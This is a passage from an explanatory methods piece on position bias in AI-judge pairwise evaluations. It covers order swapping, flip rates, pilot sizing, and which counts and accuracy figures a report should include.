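A developer who pays for a second call should generally swap the order, because repeating the same prompt reduces only rerun noise, which is often small. In a pilot by Ayyagari, two judges' verdicts changed between 2.9% and 7.6% of the time on reruns with the order fixed. When Han and Kim repeated their two-order test two more times on 500 battles, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same combined verdict every time, although swapping the order changed about 14% of its verdicts.

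One compromise is to test about 200 pairs in both orders first. If 20% of them flip, the true rate is probably between 14% and 26%, which is precise enough to choose between the two designs. The pilot should cover every task in the benchmark, since flip rates vary by task.

### What to report

A report needs to state which rule it used for flipped pairs, the retention rate, the direction of the flips, and the results with and without the flipped pairs. For two systems and no ties, a reader can work out everything except the rule from four counts. In the example, these are 30 pairs that A won in both orders, 20 that B won in both, 40 flips that favored the first position, and 10 that favored the second. The same counts give A's win rate under a fixed order, which is 70% if A always comes first and 40% if it always comes second. The ratio of 40 to 10 gives an order effect of about 0.7 in log-odds.

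If the judge can declare ties, the report should count stable ties and partial changes separately. If the benchmark covers several systems or tasks, the report should give the counts for each one, since an overall retention rate of 80% could hide a rate of 40% on writing tasks.

Accuracy against human labels should also be reported with the share of pairs it covers. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) reports three numbers for AI judges that score workplace documents and other responses: accuracy on the pairs where the judge prefers one response, the share of pairs where it does, and accuracy on all pairs with half credit for ties. Llama 3.3 70B was 63.1% accurate when it had a preference, about the same as the typical judge's score on all pairs. But it had a preference on only 5.1% of pairs, and its accuracy on all pairs was 50.7%, barely better than guessing. Its ties came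 from equal scores rather than from verdicts that flipped with response order, but a consistency filter that keeps very few pairs can make a judge look better than it is in the same way.

If the judge saw each pair only once, flips can't be counted. Yagubyan recommends that such reports state that the order was random and give the number of trials and a confidence interval. Win rates by position are also worth adding because they show how strongly the judge favored one position.
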